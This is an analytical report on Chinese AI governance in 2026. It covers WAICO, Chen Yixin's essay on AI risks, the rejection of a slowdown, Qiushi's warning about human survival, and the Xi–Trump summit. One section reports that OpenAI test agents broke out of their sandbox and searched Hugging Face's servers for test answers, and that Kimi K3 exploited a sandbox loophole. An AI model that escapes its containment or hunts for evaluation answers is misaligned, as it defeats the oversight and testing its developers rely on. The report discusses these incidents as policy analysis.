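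There is demand for what China is offering. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the more than 1,500 submissions, according to Graylin, most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own abilities. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's technology ministry said joining WAICO reflected the country's commitment to AI and strengthened its partnerships. *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026) describes Oman's reasons in similar terms. Neither article reports that the government expects anything as specific as chips or money, so the two governments' statements are better evidence of goodwill than of benefits.

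Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that popular Chinese open-source tools give Beijing a rare chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology, because the United States offers few cheap and open alternatives. She sees WAICO as a way to bring the Global South into that system. Chinese developers have an obvious commercial interest in this. Graylin found that they earn little at home from text services and general assistants, and that foreign demand has become their main source of growth. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that the conference, which was also a trade fair, produced a record 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of intended purchases, 25 per cent more than the year before. Buyers can still change their minds, and the figure does not show how much of the business was with poorer countries.

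Xi's specific promises are not very good sales tools. A country that receives weather warnings does not have to buy anything else. The cooperation centres look more commercial because they focus on the use of AI, and officials who train on Chinese systems may later order those systems.

The third explanation is that China wants standing. Xinhua's headline presented WAICO as mankind's achievement, but Xi called it a "major move by China" and a milestone in the history of AI. Shanghai's vice-mayor described the conference as China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI. The strongest evidence is Xi's speech to the scientists nine days earlier. He told them to publicise Chinese proposals and to raise China's "say and influence" in making international rules, whereas in Shanghai he talked about consensus. The official summary of the speech to the scientists mentions publicising the proposals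 but omits the goal of raising China's influence.

A say in the rules brings practical benefits as well as pride. A country that helps write technical standards can make them suit its own companies, and one with many friends is harder to isolate with export controls.

Graylin describes two views of WAICO. The first is that China is building a rival to the United Nations so that it can set standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that WAICO's training and technical help are much like what Guterres wants from a proposed UN fund for AI, and that the two could work together. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what the organisation will do, which seems fair on the present evidence. China could have offered the same training places through a UN programme, but it wanted its own organisation in Shanghai for reasons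 of international standing and trade. The trainees may still benefit.

Schaefer is not yet convinced that WAICO will matter. China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have had little success, and she wants to see a wider range of countries sign. None of the eight that joined in late July is a major Western democracy. Graylin suggests watching whether any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks to be an observer.

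### Open models and reports of restrictions

Moonshot announced its open-weight Kimi K3 the day before Xi spoke. DigiChina's editors call the timing "seemingly coordinated", though nobody has shown that officials arranged it. The announcement helped Xi's case for openness by showing foreign visitors what a Chinese company was willing to give away.

Xi encouraged open source without promising that Chinese companies would keep releasing their models. Another speaker at the conference went further, saying China would provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The chair's statement is more careful, supporting open source "in a responsible way" and subject to intellectual property rights, and it calls for governments to respect companies' own choices. A company could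 therefore close its best model without going against that policy.

The same statement calls on the world's leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and fit them with the necessary guardrails. This is harder with open models, since people who download one can remove its guardrails and the developer cannot recall it. Schaefer thinks this growing danger, along with the cost of training, might eventually lead China to release fewer open models. She expects regulators to demand more testing before release and set stricter rules on what companies may publish.

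In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and chip technology. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, including some not yet public. Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. They said Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Graylin suggests that the laboratories may not have heard about the plan, that officials may still have been arguing over it, or that it may have been narrower than a general move away from open release.

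The last two seem more likely than the first because officials had already met big technology companies. A narrow rule could cover only the strongest models and leave the rest open. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, also expects something short of a ban. She argues that since 2023 Beijing has prohibited clear misuse while trying not to discourage useful work, and that openness is a long-term commitment that goes beyond releasing models. She interprets Xi's emphasis on openness as an implicit rejection of an arms race. The January speech, in which he wanted China to seize the high ground, makes that interpretation harder to accept.

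Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about unsafe models or about foreigners getting hold of Chinese know-how. If safety were the reason for a restriction, it should also apply to release inside China, because a dangerous model would be dangerous there too. If officials let Chinese companies use a model freely but kept it from foreigners, they would be protecting an advantage, and Xi's complaint about overstretched national security would apply to his own government.

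## The state security minister's essay of September 2026 and the rejection of a slowdown

In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could "kill us all" within a decade, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked developers to "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

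On 13 September, a day after news of Amodei's call, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency and hunts foreign spies inside the country. Caixin reported that the essay appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, under a title about building a security barrier for AI and promoting its healthy and orderly development.

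Chen's essay was probably not a reply to the American calls for a slowdown, although *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) makes it look like one by covering the essay and the rejection in one story. Chen's figures run to June, so he may well have drafted the essay over the summer, and InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. The essay is a better guide to his ministry's worries than to Beijing's view of Amodei.

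### Chen's six risks

Chen begins by calling AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and quoting Xi on seizing the initiative in that competition (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). This was closer to Xi's combative language of 2018 than to the April 2025 readout. Chen then summarises Xi's guidance on AI, in which innovation is the main driving force and security the baseline requirement. Even the minister in charge of state security didn't ask for security to come before development, though he was repeating Xi in this part of the essay.

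The list of risks that follows contains more of his own material. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial news service, reprinted it.

| Chen's order | What he describes | Who or what he holds responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Fake video, AI-written text and automated accounts that spread political rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| 2. Cyberattacks | Models that find software flaws in bulk and carry out complex hacking tasks | Some countries and organisations |
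| 3. Stolen and leaked secrets | AI tools that collect state, commercial and personal data | Foreign spies, careless Chinese users and insecure agents |
| 4. Unequal development | Entity lists, technology controls, monopolised standards and closed-source ecosystems | "Relevant countries" that lead in AI |
| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible | The technology, and laws that lag behind it |
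| 6. Warfare | Algorithms that help armies find targets and strike them | Armed forces, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Chen puts political security first, as Xi does in his ranking of the kinds of security. Chen says that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and that Chinese models were processing over 140 trillion tokens a day. He argues that enemies can now produce propaganda cheaply and in bulk, and wage "cognitive war" on China's political system and ideology, but he gives no example of such a campaign. The magazine's readers include the officials who police online content, which is another reason to start with political security.

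Chen is more concrete about cyberattacks. He says two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark the start of a period in which attack and defence become fully automatic, and he fears for China's critical infrastructure. He attributes the danger to who has these models and how they use them, and does not suggest that the models might act against their owners.

Chen returns to foreign closed models under the fourth risk, this time as something China is denied. He says that countries with a lead in AI invoke national security to keep others from importing advanced technology, using entity lists, technology controls, monopolised standards and, last on his list, closed-source ecosystems. He doesn't name the United States here but is obviously referring to it, and InternetUA notes the similarity to Xi's complaint in July about overstretching national security.

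These two passages are in tension. If Anthropic published Mythos for anyone to download, many more groups could use it to attack Chinese networks. Chen also worries about openness in his third risk. He criticises "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for the open-source agent OpenClaw, because outsiders could take over users' devices through it. His complaints are consistent only if the underlying problem is that rivals hold powerful tools that China lacks. That security concern gives China a reason to build such tools sooner.

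Foreign readers got a less specific version. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) covers all six risks but omits the names of the American models and any mention of closed-source ecosystems or the war with Iran. These omissions may reflect the article's short length, since it keeps Chen's opposition to "hegemonism", a standard Chinese term for American dominance.

### What he proposes and what he leaves out

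China Daily reports that Chen wants government departments to work together more closely and conduct stronger security reviews. He also wants a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, more study of where AI is heading, and faster work on laws covering research, development, use and oversight. Internationally, he wants fair and open rules and the sharing of technology.

He also recommends more research into the basic principles of AI and its key technologies, including chips and software, which suggests that he sees falling behind as one of the dangers of AI. Chen had already linked technology to national security in 2024, ten years after Xi introduced his broad concept of national security. His *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* listed greater technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions among the ways to protect the country.

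On this view, slowing AI research would make China less safe by leaving it more exposed to American hacking tools, to export controls and to armies with better algorithms, which are three of Chen's six risks. A slowdown might help a little with a fourth risk by giving lawmakers time to catch up.

The essay does not mention human extinction, as The Straits Times points out, and its six risks do not include loss of control or recursive self-improvement, although Chinese companies were raising money for the latter that same month. Chen comes closest to these concerns in his passage on automated decisions, where the difficulty is working out whom to blame. The list also omits job losses, which worry Chinese policy experts. In China Daily's account, he proposes no limit on model capabilities and no pause.

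### "Fearmongering" and the argument for speed

According to Lee's article on the Chinese safety debate, China's foreign ministry used the word "fearmongering" to dismiss the idea of a slowdown. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who also wrote the Straits Times piece, attributes the word only to "China" and "Beijing", and describes it as a dismissal of some of the warnings themselves.

A government can believe that AI might escape human control and still regard a proposed slowdown as a trick. Xi had asked the world to prevent loss of control over AI two months earlier, so Lee's version fits the rest of Chinese policy better. The foreign ministry also speaks mainly to foreigners. Its answer shows how Beijing wanted to respond to Americans but contains no instructions for Chinese developers.

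Thorbecke says Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A slowdown by American companies alone would help China catch up, but the suspicion makes sense if Chinese officials expected the Americans to demand the same of China, or expected Washington to force China to slow down while American companies carried on. They had some grounds for the second fear, since Washington tightened its chip controls again in November without any agreement on the pace of AI.

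Official writers had made a more general case against slowing down before the September dispute. On 19 July Xinhua published a commentary on Xi's speech in Shanghai, built around his image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. It said that making AI trustworthy is not meant to shackle it, and that governance should keep pace as the technology speeds up.

The same reasoning appeared again on 1 December in a *People's Daily* article by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang calls safety and control an important precondition for developing AI well, and lists systems getting out of control among the causes of harm to the public. He wants audits, close monitoring and a human backstop for high-risk systems, and he wants safety technology to develop in step with AI, but he doesn't mention slowing down. His article doesn't bind the leadership,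 but the newspaper would be unlikely to print one that departed from the leadership's position on such a prominent subject.

The argument against a slowdown depends on whether safety work can keep up with AI development. If it can, a slowdown would waste time that China could spend on growth. Neither Xinhua nor Zhang offers evidence that it can, and Zeng Yi thinks nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe enough. If he is right, making rules faster will not solve the problem, because regulators cannot require developers to use a safety method that nobody has found.

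### The break-in at Hugging Face

One official outlet had taken loss of control seriously that summer. On 24 July, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary with a title about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. The commentary begins, "What people have long worried about has finally happened." The byline is Zhong Yan, which may be a pen name.

The event was a mid-July break-in to the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had done it. Researchers were testing how well the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had loosened the models' safety limits to measure their full ability, but had not given them direct internet access.

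The agents found a flaw in the barrier around the test and used it to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, got into its servers and searched them. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and goes through the teacher's drawers for the answers. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented" security incident.

Zhong sensibly concludes that the agents needed no malice, only a goal and enough tools. Even if a developer could guarantee that every sentence a model produces is harmless, hundreds or thousands of small actions might still add up to something nobody intended. The commentary quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent. It also includes the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.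 Zhong agrees with those who consider the risk real.

Zhong argues that the European Union regulates so strictly that it discourages innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, which makes it very likely that AI will get out of control. Zhong presents the break-in as proof and implies that China's approach avoids both mistakes. Zhong writes that countries facing these risks must certainly not refuse to develop and use AI, but should speed up its governance while they develop it.

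The evidence doesn't support so much blame for American policy. According to the commentary, the agents escaped from a safety test that researchers had deliberately made more dangerous. A stricter government might have required a stronger barrier, but Zhong names no rule, Chinese or foreign, that would have required one. Zhong also recommends that developers set clear limits on what agents may do, but OpenAI's agents already had such a limit and broke through it.

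A Chinese model has shown similar behaviour. Thorbecke reports that, according to the American company Frontier Security, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed test environment, during a cybersecurity exercise. Moonshot works under Chinese regulation, so a market-led policy cannot be the whole cause.

This is a website commentary, so it is weak evidence of what the leadership believes. But it shows that party editors were willing to tell Chinese readers that AI might escape control seven weeks before Chen's essay, provided the example was American and the conclusion was that AI development should continue.

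### Why Beijing would not slow down

Of the explanations for China's rejection of a slowdown, distrust of American motives is the closest to what Chinese officials say. It accounts well for the foreign ministry's tone and for why disagreement became harder to voice. The *People's Daily* had printed Zeng's preference for a slower pace in January, but by autumn the same idea sounded like an American position. However, Xinhua had already rejected shackles on AI in July, before there was an American campaign for China to distrust. Distrust has not stopped all cooperation either. Thorbecke reports that by the start of October, Xi and Trump had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel requires little of China and doesn't limit how fast it develops AI.

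Chinese officials may also fear other things more than extinction. Chen's list is good evidence of this for his own ministry, which published a similar list long before the dispute and so did not invent these worries to avoid talking about extinction. In November 2023, the ministry named data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military security among the challenges AI posed, according to Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Political security has since moved to the top of the list, which is understandable now that half a billion people in China have used AI.

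Still, an intelligence agency will naturally write about spies, hackers and hostile propaganda. Other parts of the Chinese state have given loss of control more attention. Xi mentioned it in Shanghai, and a national safety framework released in September warned that AI's "self-accelerating trend" might exceed human control. A different ranking of dangers therefore explains Chen's essay better than it explains the government's position on a slowdown, because officials who do list loss of control also decline to slow down.

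China's position as a follower explains more of the rejection of a slowdown. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. In remarks that Thorbecke quotes from Reuters, he said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers sped up.

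Xu's premise was already doubtful, given the loophole that Kimi K3 found. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, also warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Xu's conclusion is worse, because a company that waits to feel a danger before preparing for it will be unprepared if the first accident is serious.

But a country that is behind can have a reason to refuse a slowdown even if it fully understands the danger. If both countries slowed equally, China would stay behind, still short of advanced chips and still exposed to models like Mythos. This explains the foreign ministry's suspicion. It also explains Chen's wish for more research on chips, which distrust alone does not. Domestic competition makes a slowdown harder still. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Thorbecke cites, and any one developer that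 slowed down would lose ground to the rest.

If Beijing is reluctant to discuss the pace of development mainly because China is behind, it should become more willing as its companies catch up. There was little sign of that by early December, when Zhang's article appeared and Gao Wen told his Hong Kong audience that development was paramount. But Kimi K3 had been out for less than five months, which is little time for a government to change its position. Catching up could also make Beijing less willing, since a country that expects to take the lead soon has even more to lose by slowing down.

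## The Qiushi article and the Xi–Trump meeting of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* printed a warning that AI might come to threaten human survival. Chen Yixin's list of dangers in September had not included human extinction. Three days after the warning appeared, Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and discussed AI. The article and the meeting may be connected, but there is little evidence that they are.

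### What *Qiushi* printed

*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) appeared in Chinese in issue 22 of *Qiushi*, in the column "Focus on AI". The magazine gives no job or institution for Qing Yuan (青原), so the name is probably a pen name for a writing team. That would give the article more weight than a professor's signed essay.

Qing Yuan opens with Xi's July speech in Shanghai and then explains why AI is hard to govern. AI can keep improving itself, so the technology changes as regulators try to govern it. Advanced agents already show signs of "continuous self-evolution", and the usual tests cannot predict how far their abilities will go.

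The dangers also cross borders. Qing Yuan mentions three kinds of incident in 2026: faked recordings of politicians, doctored historical footage, and automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities. The article doesn't say where they happened or who was responsible. In war, faster command systems leave less time for decisions, and an algorithm's mistake could quickly widen a conflict.

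Near the end of this passage, after the words "more alarming still", Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and "major safety risks that threaten human survival" might even appear. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can control such dangers alone.

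Qing Yuan then discusses inequality, citing World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. By China's own reckoning, these figures place it among the countries left behind, although its companies make some of the world's strongest models. Qing Yuan also sees a clash of values, in which America and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries also weigh the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. In this account, governments therefore disagree about where to set limits on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data.

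The middle part of the article is about international institutions. Negotiators often need years to agree on one technical standard. Qing Yuan says that countries' different rules for reporting software flaws delayed the response in 2026 when a defect in an open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries. Too many forums overlap, and agreed principles rarely become compatible laws. Qing Yuan then blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. The article says these measures have damaged trust so badly that major powers can hardly cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing or joint risk assessment.

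The recommendations follow Xi's four points from July:

- develop tools for spotting risks, tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, and share them openly;
- let each country choose its own way of regulating, leave companies room to experiment, and set red lines that nobody may cross;
- give developing countries computing power, training and lightweight applications;
- start international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

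The offer of computing power goes further than Xi did in Shanghai, where he promised none. But joint weather projects won't help much with the worst danger in the article, that AI might acquire its own goals during a sudden rise in ability, and trust that takes years to build may come too late. Qing Yuan doesn't say where the red lines should be or who would enforce them.

Qing Yuan does not suggest slowing down either, but hopes that better safety technology will let innovation and risk control advance together. Zeng Yi, who had expressed a similar fear in the *People's Daily* in January, concluded that a slightly slower pace would be safer. Qing Yuan ends with Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that people must master. In July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website had explained this image as a call for both speed and stability, to avoid both recklessness and stagnation.

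### "Explosion" or "burst"

The phrase 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) drew attention abroad. *Zhineng* means "intelligence". *Baofa* means to erupt or break out suddenly, and Chinese speakers use it for volcanoes, epidemics and booming industries. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely as "intelligence burst", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

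In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term. The British mathematician I. J. Good used it in 1965 for what would happen if a machine could design better machines, which would then design even better ones. The usual Chinese translation is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), in which *baozha* is the word for a bomb going off. A columnist for Sina Finance used that term in August, in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (Yu, 2026), for a period in which automated researchers would fit a decade of progress into a year or less.

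The best argument for "burst" is that *Qiushi*'s writer could have used the same term but didn't. But the context favours "explosion", because Qing Yuan has just described AI as able to improve itself and treats the *baofa* as a process during which an AI's goals may change. A writer who knew the theory but not its standard Chinese name could easily have chosen *baofa*.

On the "explosion" reading, a party journal has accepted that AI might rapidly accelerate its own development, while on the other it has said only that AI's abilities are growing very fast. The words about unexpected goals and human survival are more surprising, and they are the same on both readings. An AI whose goals differ from what people expect is close to the textbook alignment problem, and Arcesati had told DigiChina that Chinese leaders might not worry about that problem. Qing Yuan does hedge, writing that such goals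 "may" develop and that a threat to survival "might even" follow.

### How much the warning counts for

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Earlier articles in the same family of publications support his assessment.

In June Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts* that AI was not a mysterious "digital life" and had no independent consciousness or moral judgement. He thought panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. In mid-July *Qiushi* itself printed an article by "Wen Ping", another pen name, whose title Sinocism translates as *Let Technology Always Remain a Tool of People*. Later that month the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about the Hugging Face break-in mentioned a possible threat to human survival, but as Elon Musk's opinion.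 In November the printed journal presented the threat as its own judgement.

Yang and Qing Yuan do not strictly contradict each other, since a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, but Yang wanted to calm readers while Qing Yuan wanted to alarm them.

Some people may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not ask anyone to slow down. Neither point refutes Sheehan, who was judging the strength of the language. *Qiushi*'s editors answer to the Central Committee and would hardly have printed this sentence days before a summit if they thought the leadership would object, but that doesn't show that the leadership agrees with it. Xi's phrase "loss of control" is still milder than talk of a threat to human survival, and a speech in which he used the stronger words would be much better evidence of agreement.

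In 2024 Sheehan wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that Beijing's safety concerns "remain tied up in geopolitical competition and technological advancement". That still describes Qing Yuan's article well. Qing Yuan expresses a fear of AI that sounds sincere, and also uses it to argue against American export controls, on the grounds that countries facing a common danger should trust one another.

Chinese companies are trying to build a system that might set off an intelligence explosion. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Qing Yuan mentions neither the companies nor their plans.

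### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xi and Trump revived the idea of talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a report by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, they had a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to open a dialogue between their governments.

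Scholars had kept talking in the meantime. The Tsinghua centre and Brookings, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology, because the two sides sometimes use the same word differently.

In September, Xi and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House also said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If Trump uses the word that way, a conversation about "superintelligence" may be about AI of any kind. Readers who know the technical meaning could easily think the two men had discussed machines far more capable than people.

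The new term, "superintelligence," had not appeared in *Qiushi* by November. Qing Yuan never uses the Chinese word for it and writes "artificial intelligence" throughout, even in the sentence about human survival. The White House may have overstated what Xi agreed to, or Xi may have accepted the term only for talks with Trump.

Just over a week before the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. He expected a new dialogue on "superintelligence" in which they would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

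Sharing test methods could be useful even between rivals, since each government would learn what the other considers dangerous. It could also reveal what a country's best models can do, so both will probably be careful about what they share. An alert channel would require them to share less, but it works only if a government is willing to report an embarrassing accident to its main competitor.

### What each side said about the meeting

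Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly in Shenzhen. Trump spoke of a "very special relationship", and Xi said they must "manage differences" and build on their progress. But Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent, back from China, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes. The headline of the official Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued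 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is about the relationship as a whole. Xi's reported remarks on AI were close to his July speech. He urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

| Speaker | What he said about AI | What he left open |
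|---|---|---|
| Trump | The two countries will have "joint guardrails"; he and Xi discussed superintelligence | What the guardrails are and when they will start; what he means by superintelligence |
| Bessent | People should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | What counts as involvement, and how either country could check the other |
| Xi | The two countries should address security risks and keep AI under human control | Which risks, and what China would do about them |

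The American side made specific claims about agreements, while Xi only described an aim, though the accounts do not contradict each other. Trump's wording was also about the future, so the guardrails may be little more than a plan to negotiate. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said both leaders were very interested in superintelligence but had not discussed how to define it. By contrast, the trade talks covered tariff cuts on a stated amount, about $60 billion.

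Bessent's claim is the most important and the hardest to assess. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their summaries. An agreement on all military decisions would cover far more, from choosing targets to steering drones. Until Beijing confirms such an agreement in similar words, it is safer to treat the claim as Bessent's description of what Xi said, because Xi may have repeated his usual phrase about human control and an American official may have understood it as a promise about weapons.

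Even if Xi did agree, the word "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. Qing Yuan had pointed out three days earlier that faster command systems leave less time for decisions, and an officer with only seconds to decide may just approve whatever the machine suggests.

The Chinese government may have said little because it did not want to commit itself before officials had agreed on details. It may also have been reluctant to celebrate cooperation with a government that had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that those controls, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington were among the main tests of the truce. Or the two sides may have agreed on less than the Americans suggested.

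Trump and Xi also want different kinds of rules. EconoTimes reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Qing Yuan wants a global framework built through the UN and China's new cooperation organisation, WAICO. Guardrails between the US and China would fit Trump's position better than *Qiushi*'s, although China could accept them and still campaign for the global framework.

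### What the timing can show

The article came out three days before the summit, in issue 22 of *Qiushi*. The journal appears on the 1st and 16th of every month, so the issue would have come out that day anyway. The editors could have known about the summit by then and chosen the article as part of the preparations, but they could also have chosen it simply because Xi had made AI governance prominent in July.

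If the Qiushi article was meant to prepare Chinese officials for talks with the United States, it would have left them badly briefed for Shenzhen. Its argument that no country can handle the dangers alone gives loyal officials a reason to cooperate with a rival. But Qing Yuan doesn't mention the government dialogue agreed in May or the safety channel agreed in September. The advice to begin with subjects like weather warnings is also almost the reverse of the American agenda, which began with superintelligence, serious incidents and military decisions.

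Influencing foreigners is another possible aim. Specialists abroad read *Qiushi* closely, and a warning about human survival was bound to reach Washington. It may have encouraged Americans who wanted an agreement, while the passage on export controls showed them what Beijing considered the main obstacle. But the warning appeared in Chinese in the middle of a long paragraph. If reaching Americans had been the main purpose, Xi could have said the same thing directly to Trump and included it in the Chinese record of their meeting.

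The article may also reflect a real change of view, at least among the people who write and edit for *Qiushi*. The editors repeated its warning to Chinese readers after the summit, when it could no longer influence the meeting, which slightly favours this explanation. On 27 November the journal's website published two shorter pieces taken from the article. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeats the sentence about human survival word for word, and *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) repeats the recommendations.

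The editors left out the middle part, which attacks export controls and exclusive clubs, though the second piece keeps Xi's milder complaint about overstretching national security. They may have wanted to protect the friendlier mood after Shenzhen, or only to shorten a long article. Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, the two people credited with planning both pieces, also edited the July commentary on the Hugging Face break-in. Part of the journal's interest in loss of control may therefore come from a few editors who take the subject seriously.

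These explanations can all be partly true, and we can't tell them apart by dates alone. There is a reasonably good case that *Qiushi*'s editors changed their view, because their language grew stronger over several months and they repeated the warning after the summit. The case that the leadership changed its policy is much weaker, because Gao Wen put development first in his Hong Kong speech five days after *Qiushi* repeated the warning.

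## Whether China's actions match its words on safety

Xi's warning about loss of control and *Qiushi*'s about human survival did not require China to give anything up. A government that feared AI would ask the world to be careful with it, but one that wanted its rival to relax, or wanted credit with poorer countries, would say much the same without changing its own behavior.

Actions that require a sacrifice are more useful for telling these governments apart. China made such a sacrifice for self-reliance when it limited Nvidia chips. The equivalent for safety would be a rule for keeping AI under control that makes Chinese developers spend money, delay products or give up capabilities. A LessWrong post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that Premier Li Qiang can give "all the speeches he wants" without persuading American leaders. It suggests that they might take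 China more seriously if it passed a binding law at least as strong as California's Senate Bill 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### How far a speech should move an observer

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about China. If 40 of 100 governments in Beijing's position sincerely feared losing control of AI, an observer who knew nothing else should give any one of them a 40 per cent chance of being sincere.

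Suppose that 40 out of 100 governments are sincere about AI safety, and that 95 per cent of the sincere ones and 80 per cent of the insincere ones would make a speech about it. Then 38 sincere and 48 insincere governments make the speech. An observer who hears one of these speeches should put the chance that the government is sincere at 38 out of 86, or 44 per cent.

Suppose half of the sincere governments would impose a costly rule against loss of control, but only 10 per cent of the insincere ones would. Then 20 sincere governments and 6 insincere ones would impose it, so if a government imposes the rule, the chance that it is sincere rises to 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent.

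| What the observer sees | Sincere governments that would do this | Insincere governments that would do this | Belief in sincerity, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about safety | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| A costly rule against loss of control | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| No such rule | 50% | 90% | 27% |
| A costly rule on political content | 90% | 90% | 40% |

A government that has settled on a message repeats it, so the tenth speech adds almost no evidence beyond the first. An observer who mistakenly treated ten speeches as ten separate pieces of evidence would reach 79 per cent, slightly more than the costly rule produces.

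A rule on political content doesn't change the belief at all, however much it costs, because both kinds of government want to control what people read. So the danger a rule addresses matters, as well as whether the rule binds anyone and what it costs. The example is too simple in one way, since a real government can both fear loss of control and hope that its rival slows down.

China's main measures differ a good deal on these points.

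| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Cost to companies | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | No, though regulators may follow them | Little, unless a regulator insists | Nearly every kind of risk, including loss of control |
| Safety association, 2025 | No | Almost none | Catastrophic risk, mainly in talks abroad |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Loosely | Engineering work to monitor and stop agents | Security flaws, misuse and "operational loss of control" |
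| Tests before public launch | Yes | Testing, paperwork and delay | Mostly political content |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Yes | Security assessments and some lost customers | Addiction and harm to children |

### Three frameworks in three years

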